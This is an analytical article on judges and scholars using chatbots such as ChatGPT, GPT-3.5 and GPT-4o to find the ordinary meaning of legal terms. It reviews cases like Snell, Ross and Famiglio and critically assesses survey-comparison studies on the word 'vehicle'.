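A survey is informative because it asks separate people, whose mistakes may partly cancel out. Ten runs of Claude all use the same weights, so if the model has learned something wrong about a phrase, the error can appear in all ten. More runs give a better estimate of what Claude tends to answer, but they add no new speakers. Ten runs are few even for that purpose, because a model that gave a substantively different answer one time in four would still produce ten matching answers about 6% of the time. Querying three companies' models is a better check, although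 their training data may overlap and lead them to make the same mistakes.

Agreement across runs also doesn't show agreement with people. Even if ChatGPT had defined "toboggan" as a sled ten times in *Snell*, people in Georgia would still have known that the word can mean a knitted cap. Researchers could describe Deleon's robbery to a few hundred lay readers and ask whether he physically restrained the cashier. Neither the opinions in *Deleon* nor Waldon and colleagues report a survey on whether a gun threat counts as physical restraint, so there is no lay majority to compare with the thirty answers.

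Newsom's imagined survey would not fill this gap, because respondents would define the phrase rather than apply it. Someone who thinks first of handcuffs might still agree that a man at gunpoint is physically restrained. The split among the appeals courts is a reason to expect some disagreement, although those judges also had to consider the guideline's commentary and their own precedents.

### The same questions in different words

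Newsom repeated his question and tried several models, but he did not change the wording. Waldon and colleagues changed the wording of both Newsom's trampoline question from *Snell* and the question in *Deleon*. They used Ministral-8B, an instruction-tuned model that anyone can download and run, from the French company Mistral AI. They set the temperature to 0.1 and fixed the seed, a number that determines the sequence of random choices, so that others could reproduce the answers exactly.

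First they asked Newsom's original questions and got answers much like the ones he got. Then they edited the wording by hand, looking for changes that would produce a different answer.

| Newsom's question | Ministral's answer | Changed question | Ministral's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is installing an in-ground trampoline "landscaping"? | It can be considered a form of landscaping, though "hardscaping" is more accurate. | Is installing an in-ground trampoline "landscaping"? If not, what would you call it? | It is not typically considered landscaping. "Recreational structure installation" is one of several better terms. |
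| What is the ordinary meaning of "physically restrained"? | Held back or prevented from moving by physical force or means. | In ordinary English, what kinds of meanings are associated with the phrase "physically restrained"? | Six meanings, most of them physical. The last is a feeling of being held back emotionally or psychologically. |

The trampoline answer changed from "yes" to "no". The added question, which Waldon and colleagues describe as neutral, may have encouraged the change, because it calls for a reply only if the first answer is "no", and instruction tuning teaches a model to respond to what the user asks. The prompt variant is therefore imperfect, but a fair-minded judge could easily add those words to avoid pushing the model toward "yes".

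The second reversal is less convincing. The new question was worded as if the phrase had several meanings, and the model gave six, one of which covered tagging someone in a game of tag. Waldon and colleagues think this clearly contradicts the original answer. But the new answer also began with being held back "by physical means", and the emotional sense appeared only as a broader use. A judge could quote the sixth meaning to defend the Jones rule or the opening to oppose it.

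In another exercise, Waldon and colleagues asked Ministral for the strongest argument that "physically restrained" requires tangible force. Its reply included a definition of "restrain" attributed to Merriam-Webster, but the researchers found the quotation neither there nor anywhere else online. The model made up this definition in response to a general question about meaning, the kind for which Newsom had suggested in Snell that hallucination matters less. In a new chat, the model argued the opposite position just as readily, giving the example of a child who has to stay in a bedroom as punishment.

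Two hand-picked examples are enough to show that a small change in wording can reverse an answer. This matters most when someone wants a particular result. If 1% of rewordings reversed an answer, a lawyer who tried 100 at random would have about a 63% chance of finding at least one that did. Waldon and colleagues warn that software that refines prompts automatically is making this search easier.

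A judge who asks a model one question in good faith needs to know how often a reasonable rewording would change the answer. The two examples don't show this, because the researchers were looking for reversals and do not report how many attempts failed. They also took only one answer for each wording, from a model smaller than those Newsom used. They acknowledge that larger models' answers may be harder to change, and they present the exercise as demonstrating a possible risk. To estimate how common reversals are, researchers have to choose many rewordings before seeing the answers, as others have since done with thousands.

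## Ross and later uses of chatbots by courts

Judge Newsom had asked chatbots what words mean, but in *Ross v. United States* (February 2025), judges on the D.C. Court of Appeals discussed ChatGPT's answers to a different kind of question. Niya Ross had left her dog Cinnamon in a parked car on September 4, 2023, when the temperature reached 98°F, with all four windows lowered three to five inches. A passer-by heard barking and called the city, and firefighters took Cinnamon out after 35 to 40 minutes. Ross returned about 40 minutes later.

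A trial judge, sitting without a jury, convicted her of animal cruelty under a statute that requires owners to give an animal proper "protection from the weather". Nobody had measured the temperature inside the car. An animal control officer testified that a longer stay "could definitely have been fatal", but also that Cinnamon "looked fine" when he arrived. On appeal, the government argued that it is common knowledge that a dog would suffer in such conditions.

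Judge Shanker, writing for a two-judge majority, reversed the conviction. He reasoned that common sense can help a judge or jury draw inferences from evidence but cannot replace evidence. He added that shade and open windows might have kept the car tolerable. He relied on *Long v. United States*, in which the court had held that jurors could not simply assume that a ten-year-old Dodge Intrepid in decent condition was worth at least $1,000. Judge Deahl dissented. He thought the testimony and ordinary experience were more than enough to convict, and he used ChatGPT to examine what he had called common knowledge.

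### Five questions to ChatGPT

Deahl first asked about Ross's case and then about *Jordan v. United States*, an earlier decision in which the court reversed the conviction of someone who left a German shepherd out in the cold. The majority replied in a footnote with a question based on *Long*, and Deahl responded with two more questions.

| Judge | Question to ChatGPT, shortened | Answer, shortened |
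|---|---|---|
| Deahl | Is it harmful to leave a dog in a car for an hour and twenty minutes at 98°F with the windows down a few inches? | Yes, very harmful. |
| Deahl | Is it harmful to leave a German shepherd outside for five hours at 25°F? | It depends on several factors, such as health, coat and shelter. |
| Shanker, for the majority | What was a clean, working 2002 Dodge Intrepid without significant dents or scratches worth in 2012? | Probably $3,000 to $5,000. |
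| Deahl | Was a working 2002 Intrepid worth more than $1,000 in 2012, beyond a reasonable doubt? | Probably worth more, but whether that is beyond a reasonable doubt depends on condition, mileage and other factors. |
| Deahl | Does leaving a dog in a car for that long at 98°F create a plain and strong likelihood of harm, beyond a reasonable doubt? | Yes, beyond a reasonable doubt. |

Deahl thought the first two answers matched his own common sense and explained why the court had been right to reverse in *Jordan* but was wrong to do so here. His three law clerks ran the hot-car question again, and each got a slightly different reply that began with a clear "Yes". But the question left out the two facts the majority relied on most, the possible shade and the officer's remark that Cinnamon looked fine. Deahl had a reason to leave out the shade, since he considered it negligible, but ChatGPT's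 answer could not help settle his disagreement with the majority about it.

The majority's question about the Intrepid was a clever reply. ChatGPT's lowest estimate was three times the figure that the *Long* court had refused to let jurors assume, so ChatGPT's confidence did not match what that court had accepted as proof. Deahl responded that ChatGPT's answer named mileage and maintenance as factors that could take the price outside the range. That isn't quite right, because the answer the majority printed valued a car with high mileage near the bottom of the range, not below it.

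His own version of the question got a more tentative answer. He had added the criminal standard of proof and dropped the description of the car as clean and undented, and either change might explain the difference. The two versions are different questions, not variants of one prompt. Each side could get support from ChatGPT by choosing what to ask, though both printed their questions.

Neither Deahl nor the majority gave ChatGPT's answers much weight. Deahl called his use of it "color commentary" and wrote that ChatGPT is definitely not a good proxy for common knowledge, and the majority shared his doubts.

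Judge Howard joined the majority and wrote separately about the risks of using such tools in court, mainly the risks to confidentiality. His court announces which judges will hear a case only a week before argument, so a judge who uploads the briefs before then to a chatbot that trains on its users' data might reveal who is on the panel. A draft opinion could leak in the same way. He did not think his colleagues' general questions carried this risk, and he approved of their approach because they had not handed the decision over to ChatGPT.

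### Common knowledge and the meaning of a word

A claim is common knowledge if it is true and most people know it. ChatGPT's answer about the hot car is some evidence that the danger is real, but it does not show how many people know about it. Deahl made this point himself, noting that ChatGPT correctly identified element 41 as niobium, which few people could have done. He argued only that a claim's truth counts slightly in favor of its being common knowledge, while its falsity counts strongly against it.

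Questions about ordinary meaning are different because speakers' shared usage determines the correct answer. If nearly everyone calls the installation of a sunken trampoline "landscaping", the word's ordinary meaning covers it, and no outside fact could prove them wrong. But everyone could be wrong about how fur affects a dog in the heat. The government argued that Cinnamon's thick fur retained heat, and Deahl thought it common knowledge that dogs with dense fur are especially vulnerable to it. The majority cited the American Kennel Club, which says the double coats of many such dogs help keep them cool. A poll could measure how many people share the government's view, but a veterinarian would still have to judge whether it is correct.

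Ross's case also raised questions of meaning, but nobody asked ChatGPT about them. The judges could have asked it what "protection from the weather" ordinarily means, or whether a car with its windows partly open provides it. Deahl also remarked that no witness had testified that a dog is an "animal" under the statute, and that common sense was enough to conclude that it is. It can be harder to tell whether a rule about animals covers other creatures. Sandgrund (2026), in *The Plain and Ordinary Meaning of Insurance Contracts*, mentions a puzzle that Newsom and his clerk Alana Frederick analyze in a recent article. A railway requires tickets for animals, and a teacher boards with a basket of live snails. Everyone agrees on what snails are, so the dispute is only about how people would understand the rule.

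A correct answer from ChatGPT about heatstroke is therefore weak evidence that it would answer correctly about the snails. It could have learned about heatstroke from veterinary websites without learning which creatures ordinary speakers call "animals".

### Answers that courts turned down

Sandgrund, a Colorado insurance lawyer, writes that Newsom's idea has "gained some traction" in the courts. Besides *Ross*, his other example is *Chaudhry v. Thorsen*, a defamation case about statements suggesting that a teacher was "grooming" a student. A federal court in Illinois decided it in March 2026. The defendants gave the court a question to a chatbot and its answer to show that "groomer" can have an innocent meaning. Their proposed meanings included a man on his wedding day, a servant in a royal household and someone who looks after animals. Sandgrund does not give the wording of the question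 or name the chatbot.

The court gave the answer no weight. It held that the word's only possible connotation was winning the trust of someone, often a child, to exploit or abuse them, and that the defendants' use of AI was not the "proper use" Newsom had envisioned for defining a term. A list of everything a word can mean doesn't help much when the statement is about a teacher and a student, even though some of the meanings on the defendants' list, such as washing dogs, are real.

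Another federal court agreed with Newsom's complaint about dictionaries but turned to different sources. In *Keenan-Coniglio v. Cumbres & Toltec Scenic Operating Commission* (2025), a race discrimination case in New Mexico, the court needed the current meanings of "gringo" and "guero". It quoted Newsom's remark in *Snell* that dictionaries left "a little something to be desired", then looked up the words in Wikipedia and Urban Dictionary, a website where users write the definitions.

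These two cases were about what people had called someone, not about the words of a contract or statute. The clearest refusal in a dispute over a legal text is *T 1193/23* (2025), a decision by the European Patent Office's Board of Appeal on a patent for safely starting and stopping part of a yarn-spinning machine. Hogan Lovells' *ChatGPT is not a proxy for the skilled person* describes it as the board's first ruling on the use of AI to interpret patent claims, the sentences that define what a patent protects. According to Hughes (2025), in *An LLM is not (yet) a person skilled in the art*, the disputed term was "bearing regulation", and one party offered ChatGPT's answers as evidence of its meaning.

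The board refused to rely on them. In patent law, a claim means what a "skilled person" would understand it to mean, an imagined practitioner with the normal knowledge of the field. According to a translation in IPPT's *ChatGPT cannot be considered representative of the skilled person*, the board reasoned that the user does not know what data the chatbot learned from, and that its answers can depend heavily on context and on the exact wording of the question. The board then revoked the patent because the invention was not new. GJE's *AI chatbot output as evidence at the EPO* reports that a board also dismissed a party's ChatGPT evidence in another case, T 206/22.

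The skilled person is almost the opposite of the ordinary speaker, and Newsom had set technical terms aside, so the European decisions don't settle whether a chatbot can help with "landscaping". But the board's two reasons also apply to everyday words. A further problem, noted in epi Information's *Generative AI and the Problem Solution Approach*, is that a chatbot's answer is not tied to what people knew at the patent's priority date, the date used to judge whether an invention is new. Newsom had seen much the same difficulty with old legal texts.

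Sandgrund ran a small test in which he did know where the information should come from. He repeatedly asked chatbots about "Wilderness Frisbee", an obscure game that he believes is described in only one published article, which he wrote. His dozens of queries all produced different responses, and the models invented more and more details. In June 2026 the inventions stopped, and three leading models gave him accurate and consistent answers. This is one person's informal experiment, but it suggests that answers about a rare term can be unreliable for a long time and then improve with a new model, a change that a judge could not easily notice.

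### How many judges use AI

Scher (2026) writes that language models increasingly assist judges in interpreting statutes and contracts, and argues that this may amount to improper communication with an outsider to the case. The published decisions described here give little support for "increasingly", because in *Ross* the judges asked about facts, and in *Chaudhry* and the European cases a party supplied the chatbot's answer. But a judge can consult a chatbot without mentioning it in an opinion, so most use may not appear in published opinions.

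Jaitley, Linna and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts*, surveyed federal judges about their use of AI. They listed 1,738 bankruptcy, magistrate, district and appeals judges, selected 502 at random within those four groups, and emailed them a short questionnaire in December 2025. They received 112 responses (22.3%). Northwestern University's *Federal Judges Report Broad Adoption of AI Tools* (2026) quotes Linna as saying that, to the researchers' knowledge, no earlier study of federal judges' AI use had drawn a random sample.

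About 62% of respondents had used at least one of twelve listed AI tools in their judicial work, but only 22.4% did so weekly or daily. The most widely used tool was the AI research service in the legal database Westlaw, which 38.4% had used. ChatGPT was second at 28.6%, and no judge used it daily.

Even the 62% depends on how the researchers asked. When asked later about tasks, 51% of the judges chose "I don't use AI in my work", although 15 of them had just reported using one of the tools, three of them weekly. With 112 responses, the usual margin of error is about nine percentage points either way. The 390 judges who did not reply add more uncertainty than that, because judges who use AI may have been more willing to answer, or more reluctant to admit using it.

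The survey of judges does not show how many ask chatbots what words mean, because its list of tasks did not include that. A judge who had asked a chatbot about "landscaping" might have selected legal research (chosen by 30%), "inform decisions" (chosen by five of 110 judges) or "other". Of the judges who described their other uses, one mentioned questions about word choice and grammar, but these came up while editing. Two judges reported using AI to "make decisions", but the researchers do not report what kind.

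Newsom is an appeals judge, but only six of the 51 appeals judges in the survey's sample responded, and Jaitley and colleagues advise treating their answers as anecdotes. Deahl and his colleagues could not have taken part, because the survey did not cover the District of Columbia's local courts.

Several judges in the survey wrote that they didn't know whether or how their staff used AI. Overall, the judges reported somewhat more AI use by their staff than by themselves, and 39.8% said their staff used it for legal research. About one in five formally prohibits staff from using AI, and about one in four has no official policy.

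## "Vehicle": GPT against a survey of 2,800 people

The judges who asked chatbots about "landscaping" and "physically restrained" had no survey to compare the answers with. A survey already existed for "vehicle", because legal theorists have argued over the word since 1958. That year the philosopher H.L.A. Hart imagined a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into a public park. He thought the rule plainly kept out cars, but asked whether it also kept out bicycles, roller skates, toy automobiles and airplanes. The puzzle became a standard exercise in legal interpretation, and it resembles real cases such as *McBoyle v. United States* (1931), in which the Supreme Court had to decide whether a law against transporting stolen motor vehicles covered an airplane.

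### What Tobia asked

Tobia (2020), in *Testing Ordinary Meaning*, examined whether dictionaries and corpus searches lead people to the same answers as their everyday understanding of a word. He gave participants a list of objects and asked a yes-or-no question about each, such as "Is an automobile a vehicle?" Some answered from their own sense of the word. Others got only a dictionary definition or a set of corpus results. He replaced "vehicle" in these materials with the invented word "ailac" so that participants could not rely on what they already knew.

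The definition led judges to count too many things as vehicles, while the corpus results led them to count too few. Most judges who used the definition, "a means of carrying or transporting something", counted a baby carrier as a vehicle. About 81% of those who used the corpus results excluded airplanes, although most judges who relied on their own sense of the word included them.

The answers people gave without either tool later became the benchmark for chatbots. Tobia shared the exact percentages for lay participants with the law professors Engel and McAdams, who printed them in *Asking GPT for the Ordinary Meaning of Statutory Terms* (2024). The share who answered "yes" was 94.5% for a bus, 67.1% for a bicycle, 45.2% for a canoe, 31.5% for a skateboard and 5.5% for a pair of crutches.

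Engel and McAdams describe these as the answers of 2,835 people, but far fewer people rated each object. That figure is the total for Tobia's largest experiment, which assigned each participant to one of ten words, including "weapon", "furniture" and "labor", and to one of four conditions. All the percentages Engel and McAdams report are multiples of 1/73, which suggests that only 73 people rated each object using their own understanding of the word. The usual margin of error for a sample of that size is about 11 points either way, and a wheelchair counts as a vehicle by only 37 votes to 36. Tobia's comparison of lay people with legal experts comes from a separate experiment, in which 201 online workers rated 25 objects in three conditions.

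Five of the 73 apparently answered that "a vehicle", one of the items on the list, is not a vehicle. Tobia found similar answers from about 5% of each group he surveyed and suggests that a few people may have answered at random or without paying attention.

Deciding from these percentages which objects are vehicles requires a cutoff. With a simple majority of lay respondents as the cutoff, 14 of the 25 objects are vehicles. With a 75% cutoff, only ten are, and airplanes miss by about one percentage point. With a 90% cutoff, only six are. Tobia calculates results for all three cutoffs and does not choose among them.

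### Judges and law students

Tobia also emailed about 700 American judges, of whom 96 completed the experiment, and recruited 232 law students from Harvard, Yale and Columbia. He divided both groups among the same three conditions as the online workers. Judges, students and lay people gave very similar answers when they relied on their own understanding. All three groups split roughly in half over whether a canoe is a vehicle, so legal training did not produce agreement in doubtful cases.

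The only difference he found was that judges were more likely than lay participants to answer "yes", with odds 1.54 times as high across the three conditions combined (p = 0.025). If lay people split evenly on an object, about 61% of judges would answer "yes". The students did not differ detectably from the lay participants. The figure for judges combines those who used their own understanding with those who used a definition or corpus results, so it does not show that judges use "vehicle" more broadly in everyday life. With only about 32 judges in each condition, the experiment could also have missed sizable differences on particular objects.

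The similarity may not extend to words disputed in court, which Martínez later tested. Tobia's participants judged a familiar noun on its own, without a contract, a precedent or a setting such as a park. Lee and Mouritsen, whose corpus method Tobia had criticized, objected that his data ignored the surrounding words and the situation in which someone uses them. Engel and McAdams concede that survey answers are only indirect evidence of how people understand language, but prefer to start with them, partly because the three groups agreed so closely.

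### Four ways to ask GPT-3.5

Engel and McAdams asked GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI has long since superseded, about each of the same 25 objects 100 times. GPT-4 was already available, but they feared that its greater accuracy would come with less varied answers. They wanted something like a sample of people, so that they could distinguish a word on which 51% of speakers say "yes" from one on which 99% do. They set the temperature to 1, at which the answers should follow the model's own probabilities.

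Judge Newsom suggested in *Deleon* that variation in a chatbot's answers might reflect variation among speakers, but he did not compare the two. Engel and McAdams made that comparison. They first asked GPT directly, "Is the following a vehicle", followed by the name of the object.

| Object | Lay participants answering "yes" | GPT-3.5 Turbo answering "yes" to the direct query |
|---|---|---|
| Truck | 97.3% | 100% |
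| Airplane | 74.0% | 100% |
| Bicycle | 67.1% | 100% |
| Wheelchair | 50.7% | more than 85% |
| Toy car | 30.1% | more than 85% |
| Drone | 19.2% | more than 85% |
| Crutches | 5.5% | 0% |

The model answered "yes" every time for 11 objects and "no" every time for three. A judge who asked it about a bicycle 100 times would have seen no sign that a third of the survey participants disagreed. For the toy car and the drone, the model usually disagreed with most lay participants. At least for this model and this question, variation in the model's answers was a poor guide to disagreement among people.

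Engel and McAdams used the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test to compare GPT's percentages with the survey's. At every level from 0 to 100%, the test compares the share of the 25 objects in each set that score at or below that level. In the survey, for example, 11 objects (44%) score below 50%. If only six (24%) of the model's did, the gap at that level would be 20 points. The test takes the largest gap and calculates a p-value, the probability of a gap at least that large if both sets came from the same distribution. Researchers conventionally treat a p-value below 0.05 as evidence of a difference. The direct query produced a p-value of 0.0054, so the two sets clearly differed.

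Next they asked GPT to define "vehicle" before classifying each object, because writing out intermediate steps often improves a model's answers. Newsom had asked his questions about landscaping in the same order. GPT's definitions sounded like dictionary entries, such as "a machine that is designed or used to transport people or goods". The classifications became slightly more extreme, with 12 objects now at 100%, and the p-value fell to 0.0018.

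They then changed the prompt, telling GPT that 2,835 people had been asked whether an object was a vehicle and asking what percentage had said "yes". Economists use similar questions in experiments to learn what people believe about one another. GPT's estimates for a single object ranged from 0 to 100%, so the averages for nearly all the objects were close to the middle. The model no longer separated trucks from crutches very well, and the p-value was 0.0019.

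Finally, Engel and McAdams kept the question about other people's answers but replaced the percentage with seven phrases, from "(almost) none" through "about half of them" to "(almost) all". The p-value rose to 0.2798, and the test no longer detected a difference. They think the phrases worked better because language models handle words more easily than quantities, much as children do before they learn formal mathematics. This is plausible, since little besides the answer scale had changed. But they based the explanation on the same 25 objects, so testing it would require a word other than "vehicle".

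Even with the improved fit, GPT's estimates were too high for several objects that most people say are not vehicles, including toy cars, drones and roller skates. The estimates were close to the survey for objects that most people call vehicles. A court following the model could therefore read a ban on vehicles too broadly. Engel and McAdams acknowledge this risk and advise skeptical users to check the results by other methods. They call the work an initial proof of concept and stress that three logical, plausible prompts had given unreliable results.

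### Adding a rule, a purpose or a date

After choosing the seven-phrase prompt, Engel and McAdams gave GPT some of the context that Tobia's questions had lacked. When they told the model they were asking because a rule banned vehicles from the park, it became more cautious. They also compared five rules containing the word "vehicle" and six purposes for the park rule. In one of the six, visitors had complained about noise and air pollution from vehicles.

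GPT should be sensitive to context, since people read a ban prompted by exhaust fumes differently from the word "vehicle" on its own. But Tobia's survey did not cover these rules or purposes, so it cannot show whether GPT's answers moved in the right direction or by the right amount. A lawyer could also influence the result by choosing which purpose to give GPT, and the parties to a case often disagree about the purpose.

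In their last set of prompts, Engel and McAdams asked about the 1950s, when Hart devised his example. They asked in one version whether people at that time would have thought an object was a vehicle, and in another whether people would have placed it within the general scope of the word. The distinction matters for later inventions, because people who had never seen a modern drone could still have had an idea of a vehicle broad enough to include one.

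Asking a model to predict how earlier speakers would have answered might get around Newsom's difficulty with old texts, but the model still draws on later writing. The prediction is also hard to check because, as Tobia points out, nobody has direct access to facts about past meaning. Good performance on present-day English would be only indirect evidence that a model can reconstruct the English of the 1950s.

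### Kruse's simulated participants

Kruse (2025), in *The Ordinary Meaning Bot*, tried to imitate the individual people whose answers make up the averages. He was replying to the linguist Stefan Gries, who favors a corpus method based on embeddings in *Ordinary Meaning in Legal Interpretation* (2026). Embeddings represent words as lists of numbers according to how people use them. Gries considers this method easier to replicate than asking a language model. Kruse objects that judges would need expert witnesses to carry it out, and that each side would hire its own.

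Kruse used GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model that has also been replaced by newer ones. He chose ten traits that might affect what someone calls a vehicle, including age, education and vehicle ownership, and estimated how common they were among workers on Mechanical Turk, the website where Tobia recruited his lay participants. From these estimates he generated 2,835 imaginary participants, or "agents", and sorted them into groups of 25 with similar traits.

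Kruse described each group to GPT-4o by its most common traits, rather than having the model answer as each agent separately. He asked it to predict the group's answer using seven phrases for ranges of percentages. He repeated this 50 times at a temperature of 0.9, which gave roughly 5,700 predictions for each object across about 114 groups. The prompt also included a short hint that online survey takers vary in attentiveness.

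The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test gave a p-value of 0.915, and Kruse's chart shows the simulated and human percentages close together for nearly all the objects. He concludes that language models could do the same job as human surveys, at least for current, everyday language.

The matching number of participants means less than it seems to, because Kruse modeled Mechanical Turk workers in general rather than the individuals in Tobia's survey. Simulating thousands of workers also cannot make up for the small number of real people who rated each object.

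It is also unclear whether the demographic profiles helped. Kruse used a newer model as well as a different method, and does not report how GPT-4o would have answered Engel and McAdams's simpler prompt, so the improvement might come from the model alone. The hint about attention may also have contributed, by leading the model to predict some careless answers. That would bring its results closer to the survey's, in which a few people denied that a vehicle is a vehicle, but careless answers are not evidence of what the word means.

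### Choosing a prompt by its fit to known answers

Engel and McAdams tried four prompts and kept the one that best matched Tobia's results. If someone compares enough prompts with the same 25 percentages, one may match well partly by luck or because it happens to suit those objects. It will then probably score worse on new words. The usual safeguard is to choose the prompt on one set of questions and test it on another.

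Tobia had already collected the data for such a test. His largest experiment covered nine words besides "vehicle", with 25 possible examples of each, so human answers exist for 225 more items. Engel and McAdams could have applied their prompt unchanged to "weapon" or "furniture", but both they and Kruse tested only "vehicle". Kruse does not report trying other prompts, but he made many choices, including the ten traits, the groups of 25 and the hint about attention. A reader cannot tell whether he would have made the same choices without knowing the survey results.

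"Vehicle" is also an unusually favorable word for testing GPT. In January 2024, Engel and McAdams searched a database and found 2,602 law review articles with "vehicle" and "park" in the same sentence. Few words in insurance policies have received that much attention, so GPT's success with "vehicle" is weak evidence of how it would do with terms that people rarely discuss.

To keep lawyers from trying prompts until one helps their client, Kruse built a website, the "ordinary meaning bot" of his title, where users cannot change the prompt or the temperature. This would prevent some manipulation, but if the fixed prompt is a bad one for a particular word, everyone would get the same error. Someone also has to choose the settings. Pruss and Allen, of the University of Illinois Chicago and the University of Pittsburgh School of Law, argue that using language models this way draws attention to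 the discretion involved in inferring ordinary meaning. The four prompts illustrate this, since each produced different results for the same word.

### The survey may be in the training data

Tobia published his results in 2020, so both models' training data could have included them. Kruse admits that he cannot rule out this contamination but argues that it cannot fully explain his results. Engel and McAdams had asked directly about the averages, which were published, while Kruse asked about groups of people whose individual answers were not published. He reasons that if the models were recalling the survey, their more direct question should have fit the survey better than his, but it fit worse.

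This argument would be stronger if both studies had used the same model. GPT-4o may have learned things from or about Tobia's article that GPT-3.5 Turbo had not, and someone who knows a group's average answer can use it to guess what smaller groups within it answered. Engel and McAdams's failed percentage prompt is better evidence against simple recall, because a model that had memorized the survey should have done well when asked for the survey's own figures.

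A model could benefit from knowing about the survey without having memorized all its numbers. Tobia's article reports in its text that people divided about evenly over whether canoes are vehicles and that about 90% accepted golf carts, and it discusses which objects are clear cases and which are doubtful. A model that had learned from this discussion would have an advantage with "vehicle" that it would lack with an unsurveyed word. Testing models on new words against new human answers would address this concern, as well as the problem of choosing a prompt by its fit to the survey.

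### What a p-value of 0.915 means

The p-value of 0.915 means that a gap as large as the observed one would be common if the two sets of percentages came from the same distribution. It does not mean that the simulation was 91.5% accurate or had a 91.5% chance of matching the public. Engel and McAdams say that failing to detect a difference does not prove that there is none. Kruse also describes the test correctly, but his conclusion that a model could stand in for a survey needs more support than the test provides.

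With 25 objects on each side, the test can detect only large differences. The biggest gap between the two sets has to reach 40 points before the p-value falls below 0.05. Kruse's result corresponds to a gap of 16 points, and the result for the best prompt in Engel and McAdams's study corresponds to about 28. Kruse's fit is better by this measure, but the test could easily miss a gap that a judge might care about. To show that two methods agree, a researcher would normally decide in advance how large a difference is acceptable and then test whether the real difference is smaller.

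The test also ignores which percentage belongs to which object. Suppose a model gave crutches the truck's score of 97.3% and the truck the crutches' 5.5%, and reversed the rest of the list in the same way. Its 25 percentages, once sorted, would be identical to the survey's, so the gap would be zero and the p-value 1, although the model would be wrong about nearly every object. The charts in both GPT studies show that this didn't happen, which makes them better evidence of agreement than the p-values. An average gap per object, or the number of objects on which GPT agreed with the lay majority, would have been more informative.

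In reply to critics, Kruse also argues that hallucination is less of a danger here than in legal research, because training data contains little legal writing but a great deal of ordinary language. He expects averaging thousands of answers to smooth out random variation. It will, but it won't remove consistent errors, such as the high scores for drones in Engel and McAdams's study. Kruse concedes that nobody can explain exactly how GPT reached its answers, which he considers a problem for the legitimacy of a decision that relies on them.

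He also argues that models should be judged by whether they do better than a judge's intuition, a dictionary or a corpus search, not by whether they are perfect. Tobia's article gives figures for the dictionary and the corpus search. Across the 25 objects, the percentage of lay people who answered "yes" differed from the ordinary answer by an average of 21.7 points among those using the dictionary definition and 24.1 points among those using corpus results. Kruse's chart suggests that his simulation came closer than either, but he gives no average to compare with these figures.

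## Five contract disputes and 2,000 rewordings of each

Engel and McAdams could check their four prompts for "vehicle" against a survey. A judge reading a prenuptial agreement or a record contract usually has no survey of its wording, but can ask a model the same question in many ways and see whether the answer changes. Yonathan Arbel and David Hoffman, the law professors whose article Judge Newsom relied on in *Snell*, tried this with 20 wordings of one question. Jonathan Choi, another law professor, later tried it with five questions, using 2,000 wordings of each.

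### Arbel and Hoffman's proposal

*Generative Interpretation* is named after a method in which a judge gives a language model the contract, sometimes with outside evidence such as a phone call between the parties, and asks what the parties probably meant. Arbel and Hoffman argue that courts already try to predict this but do it badly. Dictionaries and canons leave room for a judge's own preferences, and testimony about the negotiations is expensive and self-serving. A model is cheap, and they think it can also measure how ambiguous a clause is.

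They want to find the meaning the parties shared, which is not quite the same as ordinary meaning. They regard the public meaning of a contract's words as a second-best option that courts use because it is efficient. The two meanings are probably close for an insurance policy sold to thousands of people, but they could differ a good deal for an agreement between two parties.

Judges seem to need a check on their intuitions. Arbel and Hoffman cite an experiment in which Solan, Rosenblatt and Osherson gave contract questions to lay people and judges, then asked how many others would agree with them. Both groups overestimated the support for their own reading, and judges also overestimated how often other judges would agree.

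The article applies models to seven disputes.

| Dispute | Question | Court's answer | Models' answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Katrina Canal Breaches* (2007) | Does an exclusion for "flood" cover flooding that people caused? | Yes | Supported the court |
| *C & J Fertilizer* (1975) | Must a burglar leave visible tool marks before the insurer pays? | No | Policyholders would expect to need some evidence of forced entry |
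| *Famiglio* (2019) | Which of two divorce petitions fixes the length of the marriage? | The first | The second |
| *Trident Center* (1988) | Does the note allow borrowers to repay early? | No, but the lower court must hear outside evidence | Probably not |
| *Ellington v. EMI* (2014) | Do "other affiliates" include later ones? | No | Usually yes |
| *Haines v. New York City* (1977) | How long must the city maintain a sewage plant, and must it add capacity? | Until it no longer needs the water; no | Broadly agreed on duration, split on capacity |
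| *Stewart v. Newbury* (1917) | Did a builder have a right to monthly payments? | Left undecided | Depended on the outside evidence |

Arbel and Hoffman don't treat the rulings as the correct answers, and they stress that a sensible result is not necessarily correct. When a model disagrees with the court, it is at least not repeating the outcome, which it could have seen in training because all these opinions were already in print.

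### Which divorce petition counts?

Under Section 5.3 of Jennie and Mark Famiglio's prenuptial agreement, Mark had to pay Jennie if their marriage ended by dissolution. The payment was due within ninety days of either of them filing for divorce. The amount increased with the number of full years they had been married "at the time a Petition for Dissolution of Marriage is filed".

Jennie filed a divorce petition after seven years of marriage, never served it on Mark, and later dropped the case. After ten years she filed again, and that petition led to the divorce. Seven years of marriage entitled her to $2.7 million and ten years to $4.2 million. Mark read "a" petition as the first one, while Jennie read it as the one that ended the marriage. Each side considered the text clear in its own favor, so neither thought it needed witnesses.

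A Florida appeals court sided with Mark. It relied partly on dictionaries, which describe "a" as an indefinite article, and reasoned that people who attach a consequence to an indefinite event ordinarily mean its first occurrence. It compared the clause to a golf course rule that players must stop when a thunderstorm approaches, which everyone would apply to the first storm. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because if the first storm turns away and play resumes, players must stop again when a second one approaches. Jennie's reading also fits the opening of section 5.3, since her first petition did not end the marriage.

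Arbel and Hoffman gave GPT-4 the agreement and asked which date would count, "the first filing or the second one", if one party filed a petition and withdrew it, and a new petition followed a few years later. GPT-4's answer favored Jennie. To show how a model produces such an answer, they print a chart of token probabilities from davinci-003, another OpenAI model. After writing "The", that model gave "second" a higher probability than "first".

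They warn against taking these probabilities literally. The model could have continued with "The first filing would not control", which begins with "first" but supports Jennie. They also suggest a cleaner test, in which the model picks a numbered option. The answer would still depend on one wording of the question and on a summary of the facts that omitted Jennie's failure to serve the first petition.

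### What the numbers measure

Arbel and Hoffman used several methods to get results from the models. For *Katrina*, they used embeddings to measure how closely the exclusion clause relates to phrases about different kinds of damage. For *Famiglio* they looked at token probabilities, and for *Ellington* they counted repeated answers. For *C & J Fertilizer* they prompted GPT-4 for a confidence level, and the output was 90% that the policy would pay for a "substantiated third-party burglary". They explain that such a figure is only the most likely continuation of the text, and they cite research showing that the confidence levels models produce tend to be far too high. They therefore suggest comparing a model's percentages with one another instead of relying on any single figure.

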